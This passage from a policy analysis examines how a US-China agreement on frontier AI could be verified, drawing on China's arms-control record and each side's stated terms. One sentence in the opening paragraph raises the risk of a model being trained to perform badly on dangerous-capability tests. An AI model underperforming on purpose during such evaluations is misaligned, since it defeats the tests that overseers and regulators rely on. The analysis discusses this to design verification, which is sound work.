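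China already tests public chatbots, and Amodei wants outside evaluators inside American companies, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. For an international agreement, both countries would have to use the same tests for dangerous capabilities before a model is released. Inspectors would also need to confirm that a laboratory had handed over the right model and hadn't trained it to perform badly on the tests. The tests would still miss models that a company never releases.

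**Military and secret work** is the hardest to verify. A state can guard a secret project with its intelligence services and keep it off civilian networks, and many military models are small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but that physical inspection could often replace them. At a military site, however, physical inspection is the measure a government is most likely to refuse, because the same building may hold computers for designing weapons or breaking codes. Koopmanschap and Barten's proposed fallback of switching off any hardware that inspectors cannot check would be even less acceptable there.

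The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no country has ever done so. If an AI agreement exempted military sites, either government could move a forbidden training run to one. Limiting the computing power at those sites would reduce this problem, because satellites could partly verify compliance, but smaller secret projects would remain possible.

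The two governments have not said how they would verify even their looser understanding on military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how human involvement would work.

### China's record on arms control

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. It had carried out its last nuclear test eight weeks earlier. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing years before, but China continued through most of the negotiations. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, although both have kept to their declared moratoriums on explosive tests.

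In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. Beijing refused because its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. A senior Chinese arms control official said in July 2020 that China would happily take part if Washington cut its arsenal to China's level. When Trump proposed three-way talks again in 2025, the Foreign Ministry called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic.

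Bilateral nuclear arms control talks between China and the United States did not last either. The two countries held a round in November 2023, the first in five years, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, reports that in July 2024 Beijing confirmed it had refused another round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, thinks there may have been other reasons, including disappointing results in earlier talks between the two countries' experts.

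The test ban and the refusal of three-way talks suggest that China accepts limits mainly once it has enough capability for its own purposes, even if it still trails the United States. By 1996 it had conducted 45 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, but had apparently learned enough to build the deterrent it wanted. The United States also supported the ban after it had learned what it needed, so this behaviour is not peculiar to China. The pattern does not fit every case. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepted routine inspections, though chemical weapons were of limited military use by then.

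The 2024 suspension had more to do with the wider US-China relationship. It suggests that even a good AI agreement could break down over Taiwan, because Beijing may stop cooperating on one subject to protest about another.

This record is an uncertain guide to AI because old nuclear warheads can still deter an attack, while an old model may not protect a network against a new one. If Beijing mainly wants AI for factories and government offices, it may soon have models that are good enough for those uses. But Chen Yixin's fear of American hacking models implies that no Chinese model is good enough if it trails the American ones.

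China could also catch up in AI within months, whereas its nuclear arsenal has remained smaller than America's for decades. If China accepts limits once it is nearly level with the United States, agreement should be becoming more likely. But Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that racing is also most tempting at that point.

Losing control of an AI system could harm the state that built it as well as its rival, so even a state that is behind has a reason for restraint. But AI training is harder to detect than nuclear testing. Instruments in other countries can pick up the shock from a large underground nuclear explosion, while training a model produces no such signal.

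### The terms each side has stated

China's leaders have not published terms on which they would slow frontier AI. What officials and scholars have said about cooperation suggests five conditions.

- **No permanent second place.** Chinese critics of Amodei's plan objected to its aim of keeping the American lead. Some experts also wanted the United States to stop treating AI as a contest in which the winner takes all, because winning would not protect it from the risks, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.
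- **Fewer technological barriers.** Xi, Chen Yixin and *Qiushi* have all objected to them.
- **A wider group of countries.** Experts in Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, asked for "open, inclusive governance". This fits Beijing's preference for global bodies.
- **Respect for China's political interests.** When it suspended nuclear talks, the Foreign Ministry said it would discuss arms control on the basis of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and "win-win cooperation", according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024).
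- **Room to develop.** Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao wanted rules to make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back.

The first three come mostly from commentators or general speeches, so Beijing could drop or reinterpret them in a negotiation. Gao's remark does not bind the government either. But he is one of the scientists who had warned of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and he still opposes broad restrictions, so other Chinese scientists who worry about AI may not support a slowdown.

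American terms conflict with most of this list. Trump wants to keep the lead, and Amodei would keep the export controls even if China cooperated on safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the lead to gain time and leverage while preparing to cooperate with China. Salib and Simon Goldstein want Washington to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a deal. Chinese officials would probably see that threat as more of the containment they already complain about. American demands for verification would also lead to arguments about access to military sites.

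Washington and Beijing could bargain over some of these conflicts. If they agreed to a common ceiling on AI capability, Washington would have to give up its lead, and Beijing would have to stop once it caught up. Washington could also relax some chip controls in return for inspections of the data centres that use the chips. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports suggest it might still refuse.

Preparing to verify an agreement requires fewer concessions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to work on verification and on joint guidelines for handling rapid growth in AI capability. Experts from the two countries could start by testing traffic monitors at one civilian data centre in each country. Neither government would have to promise to slow down or give access to its military computers.
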